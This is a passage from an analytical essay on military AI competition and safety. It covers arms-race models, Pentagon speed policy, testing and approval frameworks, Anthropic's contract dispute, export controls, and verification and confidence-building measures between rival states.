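Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players facing a 90 per cent maximum did not behave significantly more safely than those facing 60 per cent.

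The opponent's previous choice mattered more. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it, and players who were behind chose it more often than those ahead. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. An unsafe choice also risked a setback only for the player who made it, not a shared disaster. The experiment offers suggestive evidence about rivalry between people, but only weak evidence about cabinets and general staffs.

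### What newer models change

Much of the disagreement between race models stems from different assumptions about how bad a disaster is compared with losing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula leaves out disasters, so a state that pauses for safety always loses by it, and the pessimistic conclusion follows largely from this omission.

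Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a disaster cost a state more than it could gain by winning. Their subject is superintelligence that escapes human control, and each state can either pause or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than defeat.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
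- Either a joint pause or a joint race is stable, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- The leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it.

How far states cut safety depends heavily on how bad they consider a disaster. Suppose the earlier formula valued disaster at −1 instead of 0, so that for bitter enemies it is as far below defeat as victory is above it. A unit of added safety is then worth twice as much to a state that wins, while the loss from falling behind stays the same. The formula becomes s = min(1, 4/(mη)). At m = 4 and η = 1, both states choose full safety, and the 50 per cent risk disappears.

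Governments have a stronger selfish reason to prevent some failures than others. An accidental nuclear war would be worse for almost any government than letting its rival have better software. Strikes on the wrong building mostly hurt other people, so a government that wants to deploy AI quickly may accept more of them.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI. Danger arises when their capabilities outgrow safety knowledge, which rises steadily. If the danger is small, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or slow down together, and if it is large, racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

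In this game, faster progress in safety makes restraint easier because a firm that pauses has less time to wait. Safety research can still lead to risk compensation if it makes today's version just tolerable enough to use. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Emery-Xu and colleagues find secrecy safer in very decisive races, but in their model states choose only once and cannot respond to each other.

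Safety checks may not slow a race at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories finish a dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. Audits can make development safer, but each laboratory still has as much to gain from speed. If one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow only partly. The model covers companies rather than armed forces, but the same logic would apply to a defence ministry that certifies each drone and still rewards whoever fields one first.

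### What the Pentagon says about speed

Governments seldom state how they weigh speed against safety, but the Pentagon has. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He added that the department had to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend.

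Hegseth ordered officials to measure how quickly the main projects deploy AI and to report monthly. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. His memorandum lists "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting, hiring and data sharing. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

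In the race model's terms, the memorandum assumes high decisiveness and high enmity, which together predict less safety. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* says the resulting policy treats delay as a strategic risk because it could weaken the country's ability to deter.

The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk, so readers can't tell how Hegseth reached his judgement. It also doesn't prove that rivalry caused the policy, since officials also cite competition to win funding and overcome internal opponents. Some of the "blockers" have little to do with safety. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, who oversees the department's research, has stressed that the department historically used too little AI. An organisation that takes a year to approve a data request can speed up without making any weapon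 more dangerous.

The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office are stronger evidence. In May 2025 it cut the office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). American law still requires realistic field tests of weapons, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive that requirement, but far fewer people remain to oversee the tests.

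### Bottlenecks

An army may be slow to adopt AI even when ordered to move fast. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer writing for the Carnegie Endowment, identifies eight kinds of barrier to adopting military AI, including immature technology, purchasing rules, manufacturing and officers' habits. The Replicator Initiative, launched in 2023, ran into several of them. It was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

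Some barriers have nothing to do with safety. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare-earth minerals, and one manufacturer said that building without Chinese parts was "literally 100 times more expensive". Others come from the people who use the equipment. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat.

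These bottlenecks weaken the race models' central assumption that a state can readily trade safety for speed. If a programme takes 24 months and testing takes 3 of them, skipping every test saves only an eighth of the time. If cutting safety gave each state half as much extra performance as the model assumes, the two bitter enemies with m = 4 would choose full safety instead of half safety.

A government under pressure cuts what is easiest to cut. Building a domestic battery industry takes years, whereas one memorandum was enough to remove most of the testing staff. A government may therefore give up a lot of safety for very little speed, particularly if its leaders overestimate how long testing takes.

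### Whether war rewards reliable weapons

The obvious objection to the race models is that unreliable weapons lose wars. In these models, more safety means less performance, but a drone that crashes when the enemy jams it is both unsafe and useless. An army that wants to win should therefore want thorough testing.

Steckler's cases support this. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine because limited early testing had left it unprepared for electronic warfare there. In Vietnam, the Pentagon rushed the M-16 rifle into service and left Marines with a weapon prone to failure. The missile-defence system THAAD failed tests for years after its first trials in 1995, and its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that the causes were rushed development and poor quality control. Rushing therefore delayed the system, which the army did not field until 2008. An Atlantic Council report on military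 AI likewise recommends testing systems in battlefield conditions they were not trained on, and preparing troops to use AI with "earned confidence".

War can also reward quick testing. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works because the drones are cheap, people still pilot them, and soldiers at the front learn within days which ones fail. None of this is true of nuclear early-warning software, which may run for decades without facing a real attack.

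Competition gives states a strong reason to fix failures that hurt the weapon's owner, but a much weaker reason to fix those that hurt others. A targeting system that finds 95 per cent of enemy launchers is useful in battle even if it sometimes marks a school as a target. A patrol drone that strays over a border once in 500 flights is reliable enough for almost any commander. No battle would reveal this fault, and no army would lose a war because of it. Market competition has a similar limit, since customers punish a carmaker more readily for unreliable engines than for exhaust fumes.

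The reply is right about many tactical risks but much less convincing about strategic ones. It fails completely for a submarine tracker, because making the tracker more reliable also makes it more dangerous.

### The case for speed

The best argument for fast adoption is deterrence. A state that fields new systems late may look weak, and a rival may attack before that state catches up. The resulting war could kill far more people than faulty software would have. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that how quickly the United States and its allies adopt AI may decide the next conflict, "or deter it altogether".

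A threatened state can't count on catching up once a war starts. Steckler warns that an American build-up of autonomous drones would need new factories, parts from outside China, and new training and doctrine. Even proven weapons take time to field. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them consistently. Rivals may also be learning faster. Kempkey and colleagues point out that armed forces now prove new AI systems in combat instead of on test ranges, which gives every rival less time to plan.

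The strength of this argument depends partly on how long faults stay in service. For example, a state might have to choose between fielding a new defence system now and testing it for another year. Fielding it now would lower the chance of an attack during that year from 3 to 2 per cent, but skipping the tests would leave a hidden fault that adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of an accidental war. Fielding early would then reduce the overall risk only if engineers found the fault within five years. After two years, the fault would have added about 0.4 points, which is less than the one-point benefit of fielding early, but after ten years it would have added about 2 points.

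These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. But they suggest that haste is easier to justify for cheap drones in daily use, because their faults soon become apparent, than for systems that sit unused until a crisis. There is also little evidence that adopting AI quickly deters attacks. Small drones have increased attackers' losses in Ukraine, but no public case shows that a state called off an invasion because its target had adopted AI quickly. Steckler finds that faster AI-supported strikes in Iran did not bring the United States strategic success.

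If the rival responds by rushing its own system into service, the chance of an attack may climb back to 3 per cent, and both states will then have systems they have not fully tested. If it decides that an attack would now fail, the early deployment will have deterred the rival. The rival's response depends heavily on whether it sees the first state's system as defensive or as preparation for a first strike.

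## How one government can manage both levels

Before a defence ministry fields an AI system, it has to judge whether the system will work and how rivals will react to it. Engineers, test crews and lawyers can learn much of what matters about the system itself. Judging how rivals will react requires diplomats, intelligence analysts and nuclear planners, who may not hear about the system until it is nearly finished. A few frameworks are meant to cover both judgements, but most of the rules in force deal only with how a system behaves.

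### RAND Europe's framework

In March 2024 the British defence and foreign ministries asked RAND Europe to map the strategic effects of military AI. Black and colleagues had four weeks. They chose about 200 sources from a list of 1,500, interviewed more than 50 officials and experts, and developed their framework in consultation with the two ministries. They present the framework as a starting point, and the government planned to follow it with more detailed work.

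At the national level, the framework separates a country's potential (its society, economy, defence organisation and military capability) from its propensity, its ability to turn those resources into results. Two countries with the same drones can differ greatly in propensity if only one has officers who know how to use them. The international level covers relations between states, how intensely they compete and how easily conflicts escalate. Black and colleagues look separately at superpowers, middle powers such as Britain, small states and non-state groups, and at every stage from peacetime alliances to nuclear war.

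They then picked ten priority issues and graded the possible impact of each:

- **Significant:** it could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage.
- **Severe:** it could put a country at a disadvantage in a conventional war.
- **Catastrophic:** it could cause a global catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival.

In their view, the most pressing issues include faked recordings that mislead leaders in a crisis and AI's linked effects on the offence-defence balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence.

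Black and colleagues did not estimate likelihoods because they thought the uncertainty was too great, so their grades can't rank issues by expected harm. Suppose a catastrophic event would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, while a severe one would kill 10,000 and has a 1 in 20 chance. The expected deaths are 100 a year for the catastrophic event and 500 for the severe one, so the event with the lower grade has five times the expected harm. But if the annual chance of the catastrophic event could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, its expected deaths range from 10 to 1,000 a year, and the two events can't be ranked.

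For such cases, Black and colleagues favour policies that minimise regret across many plausible futures, rather than ones that suit a single forecast. This is sensible, though a government still needs some idea of how likely each future is before it can decide which are plausible.

Black and colleagues treat tactical effects as important mainly when they add up, but set no threshold at which small errors become a strategic problem. A ministry would need its own rule, such as a report to ministers once a campaign passes a set number of confirmed strikes on the wrong target.

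The framework's toolkit has three kinds of measure: boosting Britain's own adoption of AI, restricting adoption by terrorists and hostile states, and shaping international rules. These can work against each other. A British diplomat who asks China to be open about its military AI should expect little cooperation while Britain is helping to limit China's supply of chips. Faster British adoption could strengthen the army but also make a rival more nervous, and the toolkit has no procedure for weighing one effect against the other.

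### Five tiers of risk and responsibility by design

RAND's framework helps a government plan national policy, but an official who has to approve a particular system needs something more specific. Shanahan, a retired American general who once led Project Maven, offers a five-level hierarchy in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, published in April 2024 on the international-law site Opinio Juris. The hierarchy builds on a model by R.S. Panwar, a retired Indian general, which specialists from several countries refined in unofficial talks.

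1. Weapons with excessive risk, which most states think nobody should use or perhaps even develop. The standard example is AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons.
2. High-risk weapons, such as a fully autonomous lethal weapon that makes its decisions on board.
3. Medium-risk weapons, which would normally include all purely defensive ones.
4. Critical decision-support systems, such as a language model that plans attacks.
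5. Non-critical decision-support systems, such as personnel or finance software.

Every level requires testing, but Shanahan thinks officials might tolerate more risk from a critical decision-support system than from a weapon. That greater tolerance is hard to defend for targeting software such as Maven, which would be at Level 4, because a wrong entry on a target list can kill as many people as a faulty missile. The level assigned to defensive weapons is also doubtful in terms of strategic risk, because a missile shield can make a first strike more tempting.

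Shanahan wants assessors to consider the knock-on effects and wider strategic consequences of generative AI in weapons, but also writes that AI by itself will not make conflict more or less likely, "with few if any exceptions". If so, governments could rely mostly on tactical reviews. AI alone probably starts few wars, but it could matter a great deal when combined with hidden missiles and a suspicious rival. A government can't know which systems are the exceptions unless somebody looks for them.

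The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Netherlands launched in 2023, takes a broader approach. Its members include Michael Horowitz, Kenneth Payne and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its report *Responsible by Design* (2025) sets out three guiding principles and five core recommendations, with guidance for each stage of a system's life. The report's central idea is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start. For example, the designers of a targeting database could make it show when each entry was last checked, and block a strike if the check is too old. This might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

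Responsibility by design works best against faults that a designer can remove. It does less to reduce the danger from a submarine tracker that works as intended, since looking for another navy's submarines on the high seas is generally lawful. The commission also proposes red lines on AI in nuclear decisions, but these would not cover a submarine tracker because it does not make such decisions.

| Framework | Who decides | At what stage | If the two levels conflict |
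|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Ministers and officials across government | National planning | The government weighs each case |
| Shanahan | Military leaders and policymakers | Assessment of each system and use | Level 1 rules out the worst weapons, and officials reduce the other risks |
| GC REAIM | States, armed forces and companies | From first design onwards | Law and ethics set limits, with red lines for nuclear decisions |

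None of the three has a rule for a lawful, reliable system that makes a rival more likely to strike first.

### What tests can prove

Armed forces usually test a system in two ways. Developmental tests check whether it meets its specification, and in operational tests, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. Both work well for finding common faults, but finding rare ones takes a very large number of trials.

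If a navy wants to be 95 per cent confident that a patrol drone strays over a border less than once in 500 flights, it needs about 1,500 flights in a row without an incursion. This is because a drone with a true rate of one in 500 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.998^1,500) of completing that many flights without straying.

A software update can make the test results out of date. Repeating the whole test within the 30-day deadline in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum would take 50 flights a day. Simulators can provide many more flights, but only in conditions that their programmers thought of. The old version's results are still useful after a small update, although engineers can't always predict what a small change to a trained model will do.

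### Approval rules in the United States and Britain

American weapons already go through several legal and safety reviews. Directive 3000.09 adds two reviews by senior Pentagon leaders for autonomous weapons, one before development and one before fielding. Under the 2023 version, the department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the head of research before development and the head of purchasing before fielding. They consider whether the weapon's design allows appropriate human judgement, whether realistic tests support the design and whether using the weapon would be lawful. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

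The policy chief also handles defence strategy and relations with allies, so the review includes someone who could raise a strategic concern. But the directive is narrow. It excludes cyber tools and unarmed platforms, and it exempts some supervised defensive weapons and any weapon that engages only targets a person has selected. Software like Maven, which recommends targets to people, would not normally need a senior review.

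Britain's rules cover more kinds of AI. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that applies across defence, from weapons to office software. Each part of the ministry has to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams have to assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The directive is based on five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. All five concern how a system affects people and who answers for it, and none deals directly with how a rival government will react to a system that works.

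### Moves in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn parts of the American policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require that people can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by memorandum.

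A repository of failures and near misses may be the most useful tool for linking the tactical and strategic levels, because it would let officials count small errors across a whole war. Its value would depend on honest reporting, and crews will report less if they expect punishment.

The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, after deep staff cuts in 2025. If these cuts leave too few testers, a legal duty to test will have little effect.

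The committee's text would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, but the full Senate had not yet passed the committee's version. The new rules were therefore only proposals in early December.

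### When a supplier refuses

Most military AI comes from companies with many other customers, so a supplier can refuse to sell it for certain uses. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

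On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also told other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from doing even unrelated business with the company.

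Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising the government's position, rather than responding to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish the company more widely. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law. It held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk.

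Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the government.

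The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government should decide how a country fights. Commanders also can't rely on software if its maker may object halfway through a campaign. Black and colleagues warned in 2024 about dependence on a few suppliers and about companies gaining too much influence over military policy. But a developer may know better than any customer where its model fails, and it can reasonably refuse work it considers unsafe. Lin's ruling accommodates both arguments because the Pentagon may choose another supplier and Anthropic may keep its terms.

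A company's refusal does little to reduce risk if competitors will sell instead. If each of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks had an even chance of refusing a particular use, and they decided independently, the chance of all eight refusing would be 1 in 256. Anthropic's refusal did burden the department, which was still moving classified work off Claude in September, though the 180 days ran out early that month.

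Anthropic's two bans also covered only some of the dangers. Neither would have stopped analysts from using Claude to draft target lists for human approval or to combine sensor reports about submarines. A company that knows its own model well may still know little about how a foreign government will react to it.

### Export controls

Dual use also gives governments a way to slow a rival. A few companies make the advanced chips used for AI, so a government with power over those companies can cut off a rival's supply. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing China's military modernisation. Nvidia then designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and the United States tightened the rules a year later.

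There is some evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He seems to have had little reason to invent this, although a founder may prefer to blame a lack of resources on something outside the company's control.

Other evidence suggests that the controls spurred China to become more self-sufficient. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than many analysts had expected. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. But this was the third such fund, and the first dated from 2014, long before the controls, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy of building a domestic chip industry.

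Export controls can slow a rival at first and speed it up later. Suppose a rival's computing power would double every year with imported chips. Controls cut that computing power in half, which sets the rival back by one year. The rival responds by investing in its own factories, and its computing power now grows 2.5 times a year. It catches up with its original path after about three years and then moves ahead of it. If domestic production never grows faster than imports would have, the rival stays behind. Nobody has a reliable estimate of these rates for China, and much of the public evidence comes from the first few years of the controls.

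Chip controls probably restrict weapons less than they restrict the training of large models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to buy unnoticed, while a drone needs only one small computer of a kind that hobbyists can buy in shops. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia modules despite years of Western sanctions.

Export controls also hurt the country that imposes them. Crosignani, Han and colleagues, in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost $130 billion in stock-market value. China has responded with its own controls, including export licences for gallium and germanium from 2023 and for several rare earths from 2025. American drone makers depend on Chinese rare earths, so a measure against Chinese AI can delay their production.

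The strategic effect is also uncertain because it depends on how the rival reacts. A chip ban may make a crisis safer if it keeps a rival from building a submarine tracker, but the rival may arm faster in other ways if it takes the ban as proof of hostility. Export controls are therefore easiest to justify when they deny a specific dangerous capability for a known period, and harder to justify as a general way to win a race.

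### One ship tracker, two reviews

In a hypothetical case, a navy wants ship-tracking software to protect undersea cables and spot an invasion fleet early. The method it wants to use has civilian origins. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit, used AI to search satellite radar images for fishing vessels, and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems.

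Radar satellites can detect a submarine leaving port on the surface, along with its tugs and escorts, but not one deep underwater. Suppose a submarine travels at 10 knots from a base on a straight coast. If the navy learns of the departure six hours later, the submarine could be anywhere in about 19,000 square kilometres of sea. After 48 hours, the area is about 1.2 million square kilometres, 64 times as large. The software can show sonar crews and patrol aircraft where to begin, but they still have to find the submarine.

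The tactical review goes well. In trials the tracker finds 98 per cent of ships, even in storms and under jamming, and officers check each alert against a second sensor. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior review, because the tracker carries no weapon. Under JSP 936, a British team would have to assess the ethical risks, and a reliable tracker with a person handling every alert would probably pass. On Shanahan's scale, the tracker would be a decision-support system at Level 4.

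The strategic review has to cover what the rival could lose. The reviewers need to find out whether the tracker could help locate missile submarines when combined with other data, whether the rival would believe it could, and how the rival might respond. The rival might only build quieter submarines, or it might send them to sea earlier in a crisis and give their captains more freedom to fire.

Suppose the reviewers compare the full system with a limited version that has no undersea sensors or patrols near the rival's submarine bases and no satellite coverage of those bases. The table gives invented losses in two situations. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same situation.

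| Option | Loss if the rival plans an invasion | Loss if the rival mainly fears for its submarines | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Limited version | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| No system | 60 | 10 | 50 |

The limited version has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the best choice under the approach that Black and colleagues favour. Assuming one of the two situations holds, it also has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a planned invasion is between about 27 and 82 per cent. The reviewers could therefore disagree widely about the rival's intentions and still agree on the limited version.

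This result depends on the rival believing in the limits. If it does not, the limited version will alarm it almost as much as the full one, and the loss in the second column might be 65 instead of 25. The limited version then never has the lowest expected loss. Having no system is best if a planned invasion is less than about 55 per cent likely, and the full system is best above that.

A limit in the software alone would convince few rivals, because the navy could remove it in an afternoon without their seeing the change. Limits on equipment are more believable because a rival can look for surveillance ships and patrol aircraft near its bases, and a navy needs months to put a new network of sensors in place. With these limits, however, the navy would see less of the waters near those bases in a war.

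The navy should not make this choice alone, since it gets most of the benefit while the whole country bears the risk. Shanahan notes that sensitive American weapons can already go to the National Security Council's staff and lawyers for legal review, and occasionally to the president for approval. A similar body that included diplomats and nuclear planners could make the strategic decision. It should decide before the ministry signs the main contract, because by the time a system is finished, it has supporters and the rival may already have read about it in the budget.

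The body should also review the system again whenever the navy connects a new source of data. Adding a sonar feed could turn a ship tracker into a submarine tracker with only a small change to the software. Ordinary retesting would check only whether the new feed worked.

Each review should be able to stop the system. Good test results can't make up for a serious danger to nuclear stability, and they can even add to it through risk compensation. A strategic benefit, such as more time for leaders to think, shouldn't excuse poor test results either.

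If few systems require a second review, it need not cause the general slowdown that people who favour fast adoption may object to. Suppose a ministry starts 500 AI projects a year and ten of them (2 per cent) could affect nuclear forces, operate near a contested border or respond to an attack automatically. If each review takes one team three weeks, reviewing those ten would take 30 weeks, while reviewing all 500 would take 1,500. Choosing the ten is difficult, because a project that begins as fisheries software may not look strategic.

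A stronger objection is that one government's review can't stop the rival from building its own tracker. If the rival builds one, the navy's restraint would protect the rival's submarines but not the navy's own. Restraint might still be worthwhile, since a rival that trusts its deterrent has less reason to fire early.

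## What rival states can agree on

A navy that limits its own submarine tracker gains much more if its rival does the same. The two governments would need an agreement and some way for each to tell whether the other was keeping it. Many people doubt that this is possible with AI.

### The verification argument

The pessimists' argument has four premises:

1. Military AI is dual-use software.
2. Software can't be counted.
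3. What can't be counted can't be verified.
4. Rivals won't accept limits they can't verify.

If all four hold, rivals won't accept limits on military AI.

The model in an autonomous weapon is dual-use software, but the weapon also has physical parts. A patrol boat that steers itself has a hull, an engine and a gun. Suppose two rivals want no autonomous boats near a disputed island. From a distance, nobody can tell an autonomous boat from one that a sailor steers by radio, so the rivals could agree to keep all uncrewed boats at least 20 kilometres away. They would lose the use of some harmless boats near the island, but a radar operator could check compliance.

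In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers rather than missiles, because satellites could count silos but not stored missiles. AI poses a similar problem, because nobody can count the copies of a model file. The closest equivalent to a silo is a large data centre. A site with 100,000 leading chips draws well over 100 megawatts, so its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide.

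Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a declared site has 10,000 chips and 5 per cent of them are doing forbidden work. If the chips keep accurate records, checking 60 at random would catch at least one of these chips about 95 per cent of the time. But sampling can't find undeclared sites, and limits on data centres don't affect models that already exist. Hardware limits, like export controls, therefore work much better for controlling the training of large new models, or bulky equipment such as sonar networks, than for controlling drone software.

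States can verify limits on conduct they can observe, so the third premise, that what can't be counted can't be verified, is wrong. Police enforce speed limits without inspecting engines. Similarly, two navies can agree to keep their boats 500 metres apart and check by filming each other's boats, without seeing any code. But a rival can't watch a headquarters use a language model to pick targets, or see how a missile-warning system weighs satellite data against radar, so limits on either can't be verified in the same way.

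AI could also help with verification, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared data centres. Suppose a country has 5,000 large industrial buildings, and five of them hide data centres. If software finds four of the five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, inspectors would have to visit about 54 buildings, 50 of which hide nothing. The host might tolerate this once but would probably object if it happened every year. Software that is good at finding hidden data centres may also help to find hidden missile launchers, so a state with a small nuclear force could see the search as a threat.

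An inspection program could also check a rival's software on the rival's own premises and report only whether it met an agreed rule. Both sides would have to trust the program and know that the software it checked was the same software installed on the boat, which is hard to prove when an update takes minutes.

States have accepted limits they couldn't verify, so the last premise is false as it stands. More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, although it has no inspectors. But the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. A pessimist can fairly reply that rivals may sign such limits but shouldn't rely on them.

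How much verification an agreement needs depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 10 to a state, while cheating is worth 14 if undetected and nothing if detected. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 29 per cent. If undetected cheating were worth 100, it would be worthwhile at any chance of detection below 90 per cent. A state gains very little when its patrol boat sails too close, but a secret submarine tracker might change the nuclear balance.

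| Approach | What a rival can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on visible conduct | Whether a boat kept its distance | Who or what was steering |
| Limits on hardware | Ships, sonar networks, large data centres | Copies of finished models, small computers |
| AI used for verification | Suspicious sites, software the owner submits | Well-disguised sites, software the owner keeps back |

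Pessimism about agreement between rival states is therefore justified for some of the most dangerous systems, including submarine trackers and targeting software, but not for military AI as a whole.

### How confidence-building measures work

Confidence-building measures avoid much of the verification problem because they don't limit weapons. An encounter can escalate when a system malfunctions and the other side misreads the malfunction and responds with force. Different measures reduce the risk at different steps in this sequence.

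**Notification** reduces encounters and misreadings. If a navy announces on Monday that 30 uncrewed boats will exercise off a headland on Thursday, its neighbour can keep patrols away and has less reason to suspect an attack. But states cannot give advance notice of a malfunction. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The agreement did not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, but even if it had, Pakistan would have had no notice of the one India launched by accident in 2022.

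**Marking** an autonomous craft with a special light, flag or radio signal also reduces misreadings. A captain who knows a boat has no crew is less likely to see a threat in a sudden turn. But marking also shows a rival which craft it can seize without hurting anyone. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. A government could also mark a crewed boat as autonomous and blame the software for whatever the boat did.

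**Hotlines** address the last two links, because an explanation can correct a misreading and give leaders a reason to wait. If an AI system fails, the officer on the telephone may not know why. It would still help to say, "We don't know why it turned, but we have recalled the other 11." Hotlines only help if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

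**Shared test standards** reduce malfunctions. Rivals could agree, for example, that autonomous boats must pass trials in fog and under jamming before patrolling disputed waters. Each state would have to trust the other's reported results, and publishing them in detail would reveal weaknesses. A standard for how boats behave when they fail would be easier to check. If every boat that loses contact has to slow down, show a light and turn away from the border, the other state can see whether it does.

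Several modest measures can have a large combined effect. If the four measures together cut the probability of each of the four links by a quarter, escalation would be about 68 per cent less frequent, since 0.75^4 is about 0.32. In the invented border example, escalation would happen about once every 316 years instead of once a century. The estimate assumes the measures still work in a crisis, when governments may stop announcing exercises and answering calls.

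These measures do little to reduce the risk from a submarine tracker that works as intended. States can use a hotline to explain an accident, but calling to say that the tracker is purely defensive would not reassure a rival. Openness can even raise the risk if two rivals learn that they are almost level in a race whose winner would gain a decisive advantage.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against two Soviet ships in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the US Navy Secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow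 in May 1972.

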